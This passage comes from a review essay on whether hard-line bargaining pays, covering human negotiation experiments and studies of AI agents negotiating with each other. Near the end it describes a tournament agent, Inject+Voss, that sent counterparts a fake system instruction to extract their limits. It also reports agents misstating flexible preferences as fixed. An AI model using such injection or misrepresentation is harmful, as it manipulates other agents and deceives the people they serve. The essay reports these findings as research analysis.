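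These coefficients may exaggerate the error, because an annoyed recruiter might report more haggling and also give a harsher rating. The comparison between good and poor offers doesn't have this problem. Morris and colleagues found less support for a second prediction, that recruits with an uncertain outside offer would seem emotionally unstable. It held in the first experiment but not in the second.

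The recruiters also lacked the most useful of Kelley's cues. They negotiated once, with a stranger, and only about salary, so they couldn't see whether the recruit was flexible about anything else. The experiments therefore show only what people assume without such evidence.

In a further study, the researchers measured this assumption more directly by asking students how aggressively they negotiated from a strong position and from a weak one. The two answers were only weakly correlated (0.19), but the correlation was 0.50 when students answered similar questions about an opponent they had just faced. The students expected other people to behave much more consistently across the two positions than they reported behaving themselves.

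Suppose this tendency makes the threatened state's estimate start at 80 per cent instead of 50. That is above two thirds, so the state fights before the leader can show flexibility about anything. If he had settled the fishing dispute first, the estimate would have fallen to 33 per cent and the state would have yielded. A negotiator who plans to be immovable on one issue should probably make concessions on the others first.

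A mistaken impression can also outlast the negotiation. Recruiters who thought a recruit disagreeable were more inclined to have a third party settle any future dispute between them. Recruiters also recommended recruits with good offers more strongly for a job that involved tough one-off bargaining (3.67 against 2.58 on a five-point scale). That job requires someone to be demanding, so colleagues would see more of the behaviour that created the false impression. This supports the third view, although the recruits acquired their reputations without using any tactic.

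Morris and colleagues mention unpublished work suggesting that one remedy is to give the other side trustworthy information about the outside offer after the settlement. If a candidate revealed a poor outside offer earlier, the recruiter could offer barely more than that.

People who judge a negotiator's character from one encounter are sometimes right. *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* from Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes an experiment in which students negotiated with every other member of a small group, using a different simulation each time. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in their scores. But standard personality traits may not capture these differences. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) found no significant link between any personality trait and people's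 scores in a simulated dispute.

The two findings conflict less with Morris and colleagues' than they first seem to. A high score isn't the same as stubbornness, and a $25,000 difference in outside offers would outweigh most differences in temperament. A hard line should be better evidence of character when negotiators' circumstances are more alike.

### Opponents usually seem more extreme than they are

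Political opponents also assume too much consistency in each other. In *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) asked Stanford students about an incident in Howard Beach, New York, where a car killed a young Black man fleeing white pursuers. The students judged whether statements about the case were true, and the researchers turned their answers into a score from 0 (most hostile to the victim) to 100 (most hostile to the pursuers).

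The 23 liberals averaged 63 and the 20 conservatives 54, a gap of 9 points. Both groups estimated the gap at about 36 points, and 16 moderate students estimated it at 41. Students, including the conservatives themselves, expected the average conservative to be more extreme than any of the conservatives actually was. Students also thought that ideology had influenced other people's answers more than their own.

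The students seem to have assumed that a conservative would give the conservative answer to every question, much as a manufacturer might expect a supplier who is tough on price to be tough on delivery dates. The neutral students made the same mistake, so hostility to the other side can't be the whole explanation.

The samples were small, and Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some students may have pictured a typical extremist instead of an average group member. The pattern also had exceptions. In a companion study of the abortion debate, the two sides disagreed about the possible benefits of restricting abortion slightly more than either had predicted.

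People who want change may be especially likely to look extreme. In *Much Ado About Nothing?*, English professors chose 15 books for an introductory course from a list of 50, then guessed what their opponents in the debate over the literary canon would choose. Traditionalists exaggerated how extreme the revisionists' choices would be, while revisionists judged the traditionalists more accurately. *Defending the Status Quo* reports that both sides attributed more extreme convictions to the revisionists. If bargainers judge each other the same way, a union that asks for a new clause will seem more extreme than an employer who defends the old contract with equal determination.

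These mistakes can affect negotiations. Keltner and Robinson (1993), in *Imagined Ideological Differences in Conflict Escalation and Resolution*, had pairs of people divide hypothetical funds. Pairs who believed they differed politically took longer to agree and liked each other less, even when their views were similar. In two other experiments, opponents on abortion or the death penalty reached more comprehensive agreements if they first told each other what they really thought.

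If opponents already overestimate how extreme a negotiator is, he can make a commitment threat believable with less effort, but he has to work harder to persuade them that his demands will stop. Words alone may not persuade them. *Underestimating Honesty in Distributive Negotiations* (2026) proposes that negotiators expect less honesty from their counterparts than they get.

### Anger out of character, and degrees of irrationality

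Observers who know someone well can compare that person's behaviour with how they usually act. McManus cites Wong's *Stoics and Hotheads* (2019), which presents evidence from the Berlin crisis that anger can influence coercive bargaining when it comes from leaders who are usually stoic. Distinctiveness may explain this, because observers learn little about a leader's position on Berlin from his anger if he is angry about everything.

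Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a leader would fight over an issue. A calm leader loses his temper in half of the disputes he would fight over and in 5 per cent of the others, so an outburst should raise the rival's estimate to 71 per cent. A hothead loses his temper in 80 per cent of the disputes he would fight over and in 60 per cent of the others, so an outburst should raise the estimate only to 25 per cent. The calm leader can't use this advantage often, because each outburst makes him look more like a hothead.

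In *Fanatics, Fools, and Madmen*, Campbell-Seremetis (2020) objects to dividing leaders into the sane and the mad, and places beliefs about a leader's judgement on a spectrum. A leader may seem biased, incompetent or irrational, to varying degrees. Campbell-Seremetis criticises Schelling for using "irrationality" to mean several things, such as emotional decisions, erratic behaviour and indifference to losses. Campbell-Seremetis considers McManus's typology an important step but too narrow, because it covers only apparent madness and doesn't relate it to apparent rationality. Campbell-Seremetis argues that leaders who seem irrational are more likely to face threats or force, and that they do worse in negotiations.

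The fishing example is also too simple if hardliners fall on a spectrum, because it allowed only two kinds. A leader might be rigid about all territory but flexible about fish and tariffs. Giving way on fish would then reveal little about whether he will demand the next district. Concessions are most reassuring when they concern what the other side fears losing next. A manufacturer that fears another price rise should be more reassured by a discount on a different component than by a flexible delivery date.

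### Language models as observers and as hardliners

Nobody appears to have tested whether language models wrongly attribute a negotiating counterpart's behaviour to its character when its circumstances are the cause. In the closest experiment, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, gave six models records of failed tasks that had no clear cause. Each model judged every failure twice, once as the agent responsible and once as an outside reviewer, and had to blame either the agent or its circumstances. In 23 to 31 per cent of cases involving two AI agents, the models blamed circumstances when they took the agent's role but blamed the agent when they took the reviewer's. They did the reverse in only 3 to 10 per cent.

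Other evidence suggests that models may judge others more mildly than people do. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents showed less self-serving bias than humans when sharing credit and blame with a partner. The agents chose the midpoint of the scale in 74 per cent of trials. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports that models also understate malicious motives. A model with that tendency might trust a general hardliner too readily.

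Models also seem to learn little about a counterpart as they bargain. In *TERMS-Bench*, no frontier model's estimates of the three hidden parameters improved overall over ten rounds, and the other side's stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) contributed most to the errors. Better estimates might not have helped much. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities, it closed only 1 per cent of the gap between its results and those of an ideal strategy. Concessions meant to reassure may therefore have little effect on some AI counterparts.

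Attributing a hard line to the negotiator's character may be more accurate when the negotiator is a language model than when it is a person. *TERMS-Bench* found that each model had a stable bargaining style, which varied much less across kinds of counterpart than between models. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, personality traits affected the scores of all the language models but not those of the human participants. This character belongs to the agent, not its user, so a seller who meets a rigid buying agent may be right to expect the same rigidity about delivery dates but wrong to conclude that the user is stubborn or can't pay more.

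## Whether hard-line displays move people, and whether faking them works

People who decide that a negotiator is stubborn may concede, or they may leave to deal with someone else. Psychologists have tested which they do by confronting them with opponents who get angry, keep changing mood or open with an extreme offer.

### What people infer from anger

*The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, 2004) tested two predictions about how people respond to an angry opponent. The first was that anger is contagious, so people would get angry too and hold to their demands. The second was that people would infer from the anger that the opponent was close to his limit, and lower their own demands to save the deal.

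Van Kleef's thesis, *Emotion in social conflict* (2004), describes the three experiments in detail. In the first, 128 Amsterdam students each sold a batch of mobile phones to a buyer they believed was another student. The buyer was a computer program that made the same series of offers to everyone. A seller could earn up to 760 points, which counted towards a lottery with a prize of about $40. During the talks, the students saw notes about the buyer's next offer, supposedly without the buyer's knowledge. Some notes included a remark such as "this offer makes me really angry", others said the buyer was happy, and the rest gave only the offer.

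On average, students demanded 490 points from the angry buyer, 540 from the neutral one and 553 from the happy one. The angry buyer made students somewhat angry too, but that didn't make them bargain harder. The experimenters stopped every negotiation after six rounds and excluded the ten students who had already agreed to a deal. By then the program playing the buyer was offering 285 points, and students still wanted 462 on average. The experiment shows that a buyer's anger lowers people's demands, but it doesn't show what deals they would have reached.

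The second experiment, with 103 students, looked at why. The program conceded slowly, moderately or quickly, and students estimated the worst terms the buyer would have accepted, on a scale from 1 to 15 where a higher number meant a tougher limit. When the buyer conceded slowly, students put his limit at 9.0 if he was angry and 7.2 if he was happy, and over the six rounds they gave up 240 points to the angry buyer and 73 to the happy one. When the buyer conceded quickly, his mood had no reliable effect on their estimates or concessions, presumably because a deal already looked likely.

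These students reasoned like the seller who sells her desk for 65 dollars because she thinks the buyer can't pay more. But the inferred limit explains only part of the effect, because when van Kleef accounted for it, the relationship between the buyer's mood and the students' concessions shrank by about 40 per cent. There was also no neutral buyer this time, so some of the gap may come from students pressing a happy buyer harder.

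In the third experiment, 77 students saw both the buyer's private notes and messages that the buyer knew they would read. The notes and messages could conflict. This table gives the students' average demands.

| | Cheerful messages | Angry messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Privately happy buyer** | 541 | 522 |
| **Privately angry buyer** | 465 | 532 |

The buyer did best when he was privately angry but wrote cheerful messages. Angry messages gained him little or nothing. Van Kleef suggests that they frightened the students, who then paid less attention to the private notes. The students may instead have dismissed the angry messages as a ploy. This could explain why a happy buyer gained so little by writing angrily, but not why a buyer who really was angry did worse when he showed it. Each average is based on only about 17 students, so the averages are imprecise.

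Farrell and Rabin judge credibility by considering why a speaker would want to be believed, and these results fit that test fairly well. The students had no reason to think the private notes were meant to influence them, but most negotiators can't arrange for their opponents to read such notes.

All of these students thought they were dealing with a person, so the results don't show whether they would have inferred a limit from anger they knew came from a program.

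### Who gives way

People who believe an angry opponent has reached his limit have reason to concede only if they need the deal. *Get mad and get more than even* (Sinaceur and Tiedens, 2006) reports two experiments in which anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives. In the first, participants read about a negotiator who was or wasn't angry. In the second, pairs negotiated face to face after the researchers had advised one member of each pair to show either anger or no emotion. Its results suggested that people with poor alternatives conceded more because they thought the angry negotiators were tougher.

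The desk seller may well believe the first buyer when he angrily insists on paying 65 dollars. If she has no other offer, that belief leads her to accept, because the desk is worth only 60 to her. If somebody else has offered 75, she has no reason to accept 65, even if she believes him.

ScienceBlog describes an experiment in which Asian and Asian American participants conceded less to an angry opponent than to an unemotional one. They conceded more if the experimenters first told them that showing anger was acceptable. European Americans became less willing to concede if they were told it was unacceptable. Indisputably's *Good Anger* summarises two experiments in which anger won concessions only when the situation called for a balance of cooperation and competition. According to Rice Business' *When Is Anger Persuasive, And When Is It Just Off-Putting?*, some anger works better than none,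 but too much backfires.

A pooled analysis of 64 studies from three decades found that negotiators who express negative emotions generally get more concessions, partly because the other side infers that they are tougher and have less room to concede. However, the other side also trusts them less. It is less certain that these concessions lead to a better final deal.

The size of the effect also depends on how researchers design their experiments, and most designs favour the angry negotiator. Jang and Bottom's *Tactical Anger in Negotiation* reviewed the methods of 142 earlier studies. In 85 per cent of them, participants faced a program or a person working for the experimenters. Only 6 per cent tied payment directly to the bargaining outcome, and only 20 per cent included any dealings afterwards. A student loses almost nothing by giving up a few points to end an unpleasant exchange, but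 somebody bargaining over their own salary might put up with the unpleasantness rather than concede.

Participants may also be unusually reluctant to walk away. Van Kleef's students could enter the lottery only if they reached an agreement. In *Negotiation Impasses*, Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2021) reviewed the tasks researchers use to study impasses and concluded that these tasks bias people towards agreement. Writing for the business school IMD, Schweinsberg describes research with Jeremy Yip in which people took a negotiator's anger as a sign of selfishness and preferred to walk away. A tactic that looks safe in an experiment where nearly everybody settles may therefore be much riskier with a seller who can hang up.

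### Mood swings

Sinaceur, Adam, van Kleef and Galinsky (2013) tested whether unpredictable emotions work better than steady anger. The Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations* describes one of their three experiments, in which students again sold mobile phones to a simulated buyer. Some buyers sent only angry messages, some sent only happy ones, and some alternated between the two. Students conceded most to the buyers who alternated, less to the angry ones, and least to the happy ones.

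People also conceded more to a negotiator who alternated between anger and disappointment than to one who was always angry, so gratitude for the occasional happy message probably doesn't fully explain the students' concessions. In all three experiments, people felt less in control of the outcome when the other side's emotions kept changing, and this feeling helped explain their concessions. Sinaceur told INSEAD Knowledge that a negotiator who alternates shows less anger overall and comes across as nicer.

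These participants had so little to lose that, by Ellsberg's reasoning, erratic behaviour should hardly have affected them. They seem to have reacted to an unpleasant feeling rather than calculated a risk. The result is therefore hard to apply to governments, which have more time and more advisers. Rice Business' *Unpredictable Negotiating Behavior Predictably Leads To More Concessions* also warns that what works in a short negotiation may not work over a longer period.

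### Extreme first offers

A negotiator can also look extreme without showing any emotion, by opening with an extreme number. The usual argument for doing so is anchoring, which means that people's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just considered. Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) helped establish that whoever makes the first offer tends to get a better price. Schweinsberg, Ku and colleagues (2012), in *Starting high and ending with nothing*, found in two experiments that extreme first offers can offend people and cause them to walk away.

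Suppose the desk is worth 100 dollars to the buyer, who would pay 78 after a moderate opening and 70 after a very low one, gaining 22 or 30 dollars. If the moderate opening always leads to a deal, the very low one is better only if the chance of driving the seller away is less than about 27 per cent. If the desk were worth 200 dollars to him, he would gain 122 or 130, and the very low opening would be better only if that chance were below about 6 per cent. A very low opening therefore makes more sense for a buyer who doesn't much need the deal.

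*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 90 studies with more than 16,000 participants. Negotiators who made the first offer did better by 0.42 standard deviations, and an ambitious first offer got them a better result than a moderate one by 1.14. But ambitious offers made deals less likely (by 0.42 standard deviations) and left the other side less satisfied (by 0.40).

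The benefits look less certain than the drawbacks. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, so the researchers tried several ways to correct for this. Two of them reduced the advantage of going first to about zero (−0.03 and 0.10). Two reduced the advantage of ambitious offers to 0.56 and 0.32, though other methods detected no bias to correct. The estimates for failed deals and dissatisfaction hardly changed. But only seven studies had usable data on failed deals, since many others had left them out. The Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* reports that Harvard professor Max Bazerman has criticised earlier research for this omission.

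Petrowsky and colleagues then ran two new preregistered experiments with 2,121 people. In one, participants were buying a pharmaceutical plant and could pay at most $25 million. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million and rejected anything lower. Participants made higher counteroffers when the opening was higher, even though three of the four openings were above their limit. They also became angrier, thought less of the relationship and expected the talks to fail more often. Recipients' anger explained much of these harmful effects. In the other experiment, about the sale of a café with several issues to settle, ambitious openings had a smaller effect on counteroffers.

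The same trade-off appears when people spend their own money. *Understanding the first-offer conundrum* (Schweinsberg, Petrowsky and colleagues, 2023) analysed 26 million eBay negotiations and found that lower opening offers from buyers were associated with lower final prices but a greater risk of no sale. *Optimizing Counteroffers* (Teichmann, Petrowsky and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for buyers' replies to a seller's first offer. Because these buyers chose their own offers, some of the failed sales may involve people who were never very interested in the item. Still, the eBay data and the experiments together are good evidence that the risk of impasse exists outside the laboratory.

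Abreu and Gul's model suggested that a negotiator should try to look immovable without looking greedy. This may work once talks have begun, but seeming inflexible can stop them from starting. In *Too precise to pursue*, Lee, Loschelder and colleagues found that people were less willing to start negotiating with somebody who named a precise price than with somebody who named a round one, because they expected less flexibility. Extreme prices also put people off, but by offending them. A desk advertised at $81.35 may therefore attract fewer buyers than one at $80, even though the price doesn't seem greedy.

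### Anger that people can see through

Most participants in the early experiments had little reason to doubt that their opponent was really angry, especially when they saw only a written message. In *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (2013), Côté, Hideg and van Kleef studied what happens when participants can see their opponent's face. They compared surface acting, in which an actor changes only what he shows, with deep acting, in which he works up the feeling itself, for instance by remembering something that once made him furious.

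In one experiment, undergraduates selling a used car watched a video of a potential buyer making an offer. The buyer was an actor who had recorded the same offer with no emotion, surface-acted anger and deep-acted anger. Compared with students who saw no emotion, those who saw deep-acted anger thought the buyer was tougher and demanded less, while those who saw surface-acted anger trusted him less and demanded more. Surface-acted anger also led to higher demands in a face-to-face experiment. Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool—If It’s Real* reports the researchers' conclusion that people are also less satisfied with opponents who surface-act and less interested in negotiating with them again.

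The experiment shows that an unconvincing display of anger backfires. It doesn't support the conclusion, found in many summaries of this research, that anger works only if it is real. The deep-acting buyer was angry about something in his own past, not about the car. If the students took his anger as a sign that the price was near his limit, he misled them just as much as the surface-acting buyer tried to.

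People don't always notice faked emotion either. *When expressions of fake emotions elicit negative reactions* cites several studies in which observers reliably identified inauthentic expressions. But in Sinaceur and Tiedens's face-to-face experiment, negotiators who showed anger because they had been advised to still won concessions from people with poor alternatives. strategy+business' *Get More by Getting Mad* summarises research by Andrade and Ho (2009) in which real and faked anger both usually worked, unless the negotiator pressed it too hard. The video experiment used recordings of one actor, so its result may partly reflect his skill at surface acting. Negotiators who write instead of speaking also have no facial expressions to reveal that they are faking.

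### What happens after the deal

Even a convincing display may do damage later. In the four studies of *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation*, Campagna and colleagues (2016) found that faking anger brought little immediate benefit but a considerable and lasting disadvantage, which they call "blowback". One negotiator pretends to be angry, the other becomes genuinely angry in response, and soon both are angry and neither trusts the other. According to The Psychologist, Sinaceur and Tiedens had earlier warned that expressing anger can make a person feel it and can discourage others from negotiating again, so it may be best suited to short, one-off negotiations.

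A lack of trust matters most when a deal leaves one side free to decide how hard to work. A buyer who has bullied a software developer into a low price still needs good software, and may not be able to tell whether the developer is trying. Jang and Bottom studied this problem in an experiment with real payments. Pairs first negotiated the sale of some software, with up to $11.50 at stake for each person. The researchers told some buyers to express anger and others to stay neutral, and paid them up to $2.50 more if the seller perceived the assigned emotion. Each pair then negotiated a contract to carry out the project. The seller privately chose how much to invest in the project, and a larger investment raised its chance of success from 50 per cent to as much as 80.

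Among the 66 pairs who completed the task, anger did not help the buyers. Earnings from the first negotiation differed by only about 4 cents between buyers told to be angry and those told to be neutral, which was well within chance. Two pairs failed to agree, and in both the buyer had been told to be angry.

The evidence of later harm is weaker. Telling buyers to be angry did not reliably reduce sellers' investment. But many buyers ignored the instruction or followed it half-heartedly, so Jang and Bottom looked at how angry each buyer had seemed. Sellers who perceived more anger thought the buyer less benevolent and invested less. This could partly reflect the sellers themselves, since a suspicious person might both see more anger and make less effort. The result held when independent coders rated the anger from the transcripts, but it did not appear with the study's other measures of trust.

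The damage was also small. Sellers rated the buyers with angry instructions about 2.4 points angrier than the neutral ones on a nine-point scale. The researchers estimated that a difference of that size would lower the project's chance of success by only about one percentage point. The damage could be much greater in a job or partnership that lasts for years, with many more chances to hold back effort, but the experiment lasted only one session.

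Most people seem to dislike faking anger. Of the 37 buyers whose pay depended on seeming angry, 11 earned none of their bonus, compared with 3 of the 28 neutral buyers. In another of Jang and Bottom's studies, students chose between pairs of imaginary negotiations that differed in the points they would earn and the messages they would send. Their choices implied they would give up about 27,000 points to avoid sending an angry message, although no more than 15,000 were at stake. Jang and Bottom also asked 110 adults about a past negotiation, and most said they had not faked any anger.

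This reluctance may make anger a costly signal in Fearon's sense. If most people dislike pretending to be furious, those who look furious usually are, so their opponents have some reason to take them seriously. The few who don't mind pretending can then benefit from being believed.

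## Whether hard lines pay between AI agents

People who face an angry negotiator tend to concede if they need the deal and to leave if they don't. Language-model agents may not do the same, since they have no salary to lose and no unpleasant conversation to escape. Researchers have mostly tested this by letting agents bargain with each other, often over a price, and measuring how much each side gained and how often the talks failed.

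### Firm words and firm numbers

Pan and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games. In five of the games, the agents haggled over a single sum, such as the price of a bicycle or the split of $100. In the other two, they divided several kinds of items. Both agents in a negotiation ran on the same model. In half of the negotiations, each agent had only a written description of its user's preferences. In the other half, one agent instead had to learn its user's preferences by consulting the user, played by another language model.

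Agents with a user presented flexible preferences as fixed requirements in 17.4 per cent of negotiations, compared with 2.9 per cent for agents without a user. They also made more extreme opening offers in most games, conceded in smaller steps, and earned 13.7 per cent more on average. That average includes failed negotiations, most of which paid nothing.

Pan and colleagues correlated each of these habits with payouts, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.39 for extreme opening offers, 0.18 for small concessions and only 0.08 for preference hardening.

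This comparison separates an extreme opening offer from a claim that an offer is final, two parts of a hard line that usually come together. A buyer who opens at 62 dollars for a desk may anchor the seller's counteroffer. He also has more to gain, because a buyer who opens at 75 can hardly end up paying less than that. Calling an offer of 75 final adds no new number, so it helps the buyer only if the seller believes that he won't move. In Pan and colleagues' games, nothing held an agent to such a claim, which made it cheap talk, and by Fearon's reasoning the other agent had little reason to believe it.

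The gap between words and numbers is probably smaller than the correlations of 0.08 and 0.39 suggest. Hardening is rare, so it can't explain much of the variation in payouts even if it helps every time. If agents used it in 10 to 17 per cent of the negotiations, a correlation of 0.08 means those negotiations paid about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations more than the rest. Some of that difference may come from the user, whose presence raised both hardening and payouts. But agents may also have hardened their position when the talks were going badly, which would hide a benefit. The results show that the tactic was unreliable, but it may still have helped in some negotiations.

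The agents' extra earnings depended more on what users said than on their presence. When the user answered every question with a neutral phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", the extra earnings disappeared. When the user spoke freely at the start and then went passive, agents earned 7 per cent more than without a user, about half the full gain. The gains were largest in simple haggling, at 36 per cent for the sale of a single good and 26 per cent for the split of $100. Agents made no significant gain in the two games with several kinds of items, where both sides can benefit by trading things they value differently.

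Anthropic tested instructions more directly in Project Deal, the market in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings. One employee wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", while another told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude later read all the interviews and judged which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Accounting for those asking prices reduced the difference to about $1, which was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold. Aggressive buyers paid about 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

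The agents did respond to their instructions. One employee asked Claude to play an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout. But the asking price seems to have mattered more than the agent's manner. In one run, an agent using the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several agents bid for it. In another, an agent using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35 after a buyer haggled.

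Project Deal was too small to rule out a useful effect of aggression. By a rough calculation from the reported p-values, aggressive instructions could have lowered the chance of selling an item by as much as 8 percentage points or raised it by as much as 18. They could also have saved buyers about $3 on an average price of $20. Participants chose their own instructions, so aggressive sellers may have owned better things. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) did find that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed.

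### Why opening numbers carry so much weight

Agents may follow opening numbers because they make poor use of what they know about a deal's value. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. Each agent had its own randomly chosen priorities, but the final terms followed the first proposed price much more closely than they followed those priorities.

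In some negotiations, the researchers gave the seller a ranked list of the buyer's priorities. Informed agents often identified the other side's priorities early in their written reasoning. A shrewd seller would have used the list to get something in return for every concession, but these sellers often gave buyers what they wanted without getting enough back. Buyers did better and sellers did worse than in negotiations where neither side had a list.

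Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to name something to concede and something to demand before making each offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. They used two models from 2025, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, but *TERMS-Bench* found that the newer Claude Opus 4.7 also made little use of accurate information about its opponent.

In Schelling's account, an opponent gives way because he judges a poor deal to be better than no deal. An agent that accommodates whatever the other side seems to value may give way without making that comparison. A buyer might then gain as much by saying that price is his top priority as by saying that he can't move on price. The experiment doesn't test this, because the researchers supplied the list, and a seller might trust it more than the buyer's own account.

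Agents can't count on this leniency from every counterpart. When an agent reveals its limit to the stonewalling counterparty in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, the counterparty's hard line works because it knows the worst terms the agent will accept. The agent then gains nothing whether it accepts or walks away.

### Angry buyers that reject good offers

Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, told agents to act angry, fearful, sad, surprised or happy, or gave them no emotion. The agents haggled over 350 products, from groceries to houses. Sellers lowered their prices fastest for angry buyers, by about 13 per cent of the retail price per round, compared with 4.5 per cent for happy buyers. But angry buyers closed a deal in only 0.39 per cent of negotiations, while happy buyers did so in 28.9 per cent and buyers with no emotion in 15.3 per cent.

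Only the buyer could accept an offer or end the talks, so the sellers could not have lost patience and walked away. Angry buyers rejected the seller's terms in 87 per cent of negotiations. Their negotiations lasted about 6 turns on average, compared with nearly 14 for happy buyers.

This explains much of the contrast with van Kleef's students, who conceded more to an angry buyer. That buyer's anger changed only its words, while in Luca and colleagues' experiment the instruction to act angry also changed the buyer's decisions. A user who tells an agent to sound furious may therefore get an agent that wins concessions by sounding angry but loses them through its own decisions.

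The design partly explains the low deal rates. In half of the settings, the buyer's budget was 80 per cent of the seller's wholesale cost, and the seller had orders not to sell below cost. No legitimate deal was possible, so the buyer was right to refuse. In the other half, the buyer's budget was 20 per cent above the retail price. If all the deals came from that half, happy buyers closed about 58 per cent of the possible deals and angry buyers about 0.8 per cent. Even if angry buyers rejected every impossible deal, they must have rejected at least 74 per cent of the possible ones, so recognising impossible deals doesn't fully explain their refusals.

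The finding about sellers' concessions is less reliable. The researchers divided the average concession in dollars by a single average retail price, so houses costing up to $12.5 million count for far more than groceries. Sellers may also concede most in the first few rounds, which would raise the average for negotiations that end early.

Angry buyers almost never reached a deal with any of the five models. This held even when the researchers named the emotion without describing how to behave, so the wording of the fuller instructions can't be the whole explanation. But all five models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old by late 2026, and a newer model might be better at acting angry while still accepting a good offer.

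### Warmth, dominance and the agent others walked away from

In a tournament at MIT, the other side could also lose patience. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports that 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other 180,098 times. Some negotiations concerned only a price, such as that of a used chair, while others covered several issues, such as the terms of a lease or a job.

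GPT-4.5 rated each agent's instructions separately for warmth and dominance, so an agent could score highly on both. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm or forceful and advocating for one's own side.

| | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a deal** | Higher | Lower |
| **Own result when there was a deal** | Worse in negotiations with several issues | Better |
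| **Own result over all negotiations** | Better | Better on price alone, no clear effect with several issues |

Warm agents did better, as MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* emphasises, but dominant agents also did better in negotiations over price, even after counting all the impasses they caused. These negotiations are the most like the sale of the desk, and Pan and colleagues also found the largest gains in simple haggling.

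Much more extreme instructions failed. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, whose author told it to use ruthless tactics because "fairness or perception does not matter—only winning". Other agents routinely walked away, and so many of its negotiations ended without a deal that it struggled to claim value even for itself.

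An agent called Therapist 2.0 was friendly but not generous. Its author told it to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It was good at both reaching deals and claiming value. Its success suggests that the other agents reacted badly to ruthless treatment, not to an opponent that wanted a lot.

Another agent, Inject+Voss, pushed hard after getting its opponents to reveal how far they would go. It sent them what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one. If an opponent then proposed worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" Inject+Voss was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for counterpart satisfaction. A negotiator who knows the other side's limit can be firm with less risk of an impasse,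 because it can demand terms that the other side is able to meet.

These comparisons have some weaknesses. People chose what instructions to write, so those who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways. Dominance is broader than commitment, since an agent can argue forcefully and still make concessions. Vaccaro and colleagues studied only one-off negotiations, so The Art of the Deal lost deals because of how it behaved in each conversation. The tournament can't show whether a reputation for that behavior would have lost it more deals.

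Differences in the transcripts may partly explain why dominant agents reached fewer deals. Dominant agents expressed less gratitude and had longer conversations, which were more likely to end in an impasse. Warm agents asked more questions and used more positive language, both of which were correlated with reaching a deal. These correlations don't show that expressing gratitude would get an unreasonable demand accepted. A conversation may run long because the two sides' limits are close together, and an agent may express gratitude because it has just received a good offer.

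### An ultimatum from an agent that can manage alone

An ultimatum works better for an agent that doesn't need the deal. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two agents, Red and Blue, cross a small board of coloured squares. Each move uses up a chip of the square's colour, and the agents begin with chips mostly of their own colour. An agent scores 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for every chip it has left, or nothing if it doesn't get there. On half of the 80 boards, Red can reach the goal alone and score 70, while Blue needs at least one of Red's chips.

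Before playing, the agents could agree on a contract. In one version, each could promise the other up to 20 points for reaching the goal. On the unequal boards, when Red presented an offer as final or threatened to withdraw ("I strictly benefit or I walk," one agent warned), it secured an average of 7.4 points more than it promised to give.

Red's threat was believable because Red had a real outside option, like a desk buyer who can get the same model elsewhere for 65 dollars. If the talks failed, Red could still collect its 70 points, while Blue risked getting none. Blue could have promised the full 20 points and still come out far ahead.

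Red seems to have had more bargaining power when both agents could see each other's chips, positions and best routes. In a separate comparison using GPT-4.1, Red's average advantage in the contract was 12.9 points with this information visible and 5.1 when the researchers hid it from both agents. Deadline pressure, which an agent can invent, was less useful. It gained 1.3 points on boards where each agent needed the other, and usually coincided with a net loss on the unequal boards.

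Red's ultimatum may not explain all of its 7.4 points. Red opened every contract negotiation and secured about 60 per cent of the promised points even on boards that favoured neither agent, which looks like another advantage of making the first offer. The agents also chose their own tactics, so Red may have issued ultimatums when its position was especially strong.

Red's advantage on paper didn't always leave it better off, either. Each chip it used for Blue's moves reduced its own score by 5 points. If Blue gave no help in return, a promise of 7.4 points would more than make up for one chip but not for two. Only about 10 per cent of the unequal boards ended with both agents scoring more than they could have alone. When the contracts covered particular squares instead of points, Red gained no significant advantage from its stronger position, and about half of the contracts on unequal boards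 gave each side the same number of squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the agents found it hard to work out a favourable contract and the new route it would allow at the same time.

### Gain per deal and number of deals

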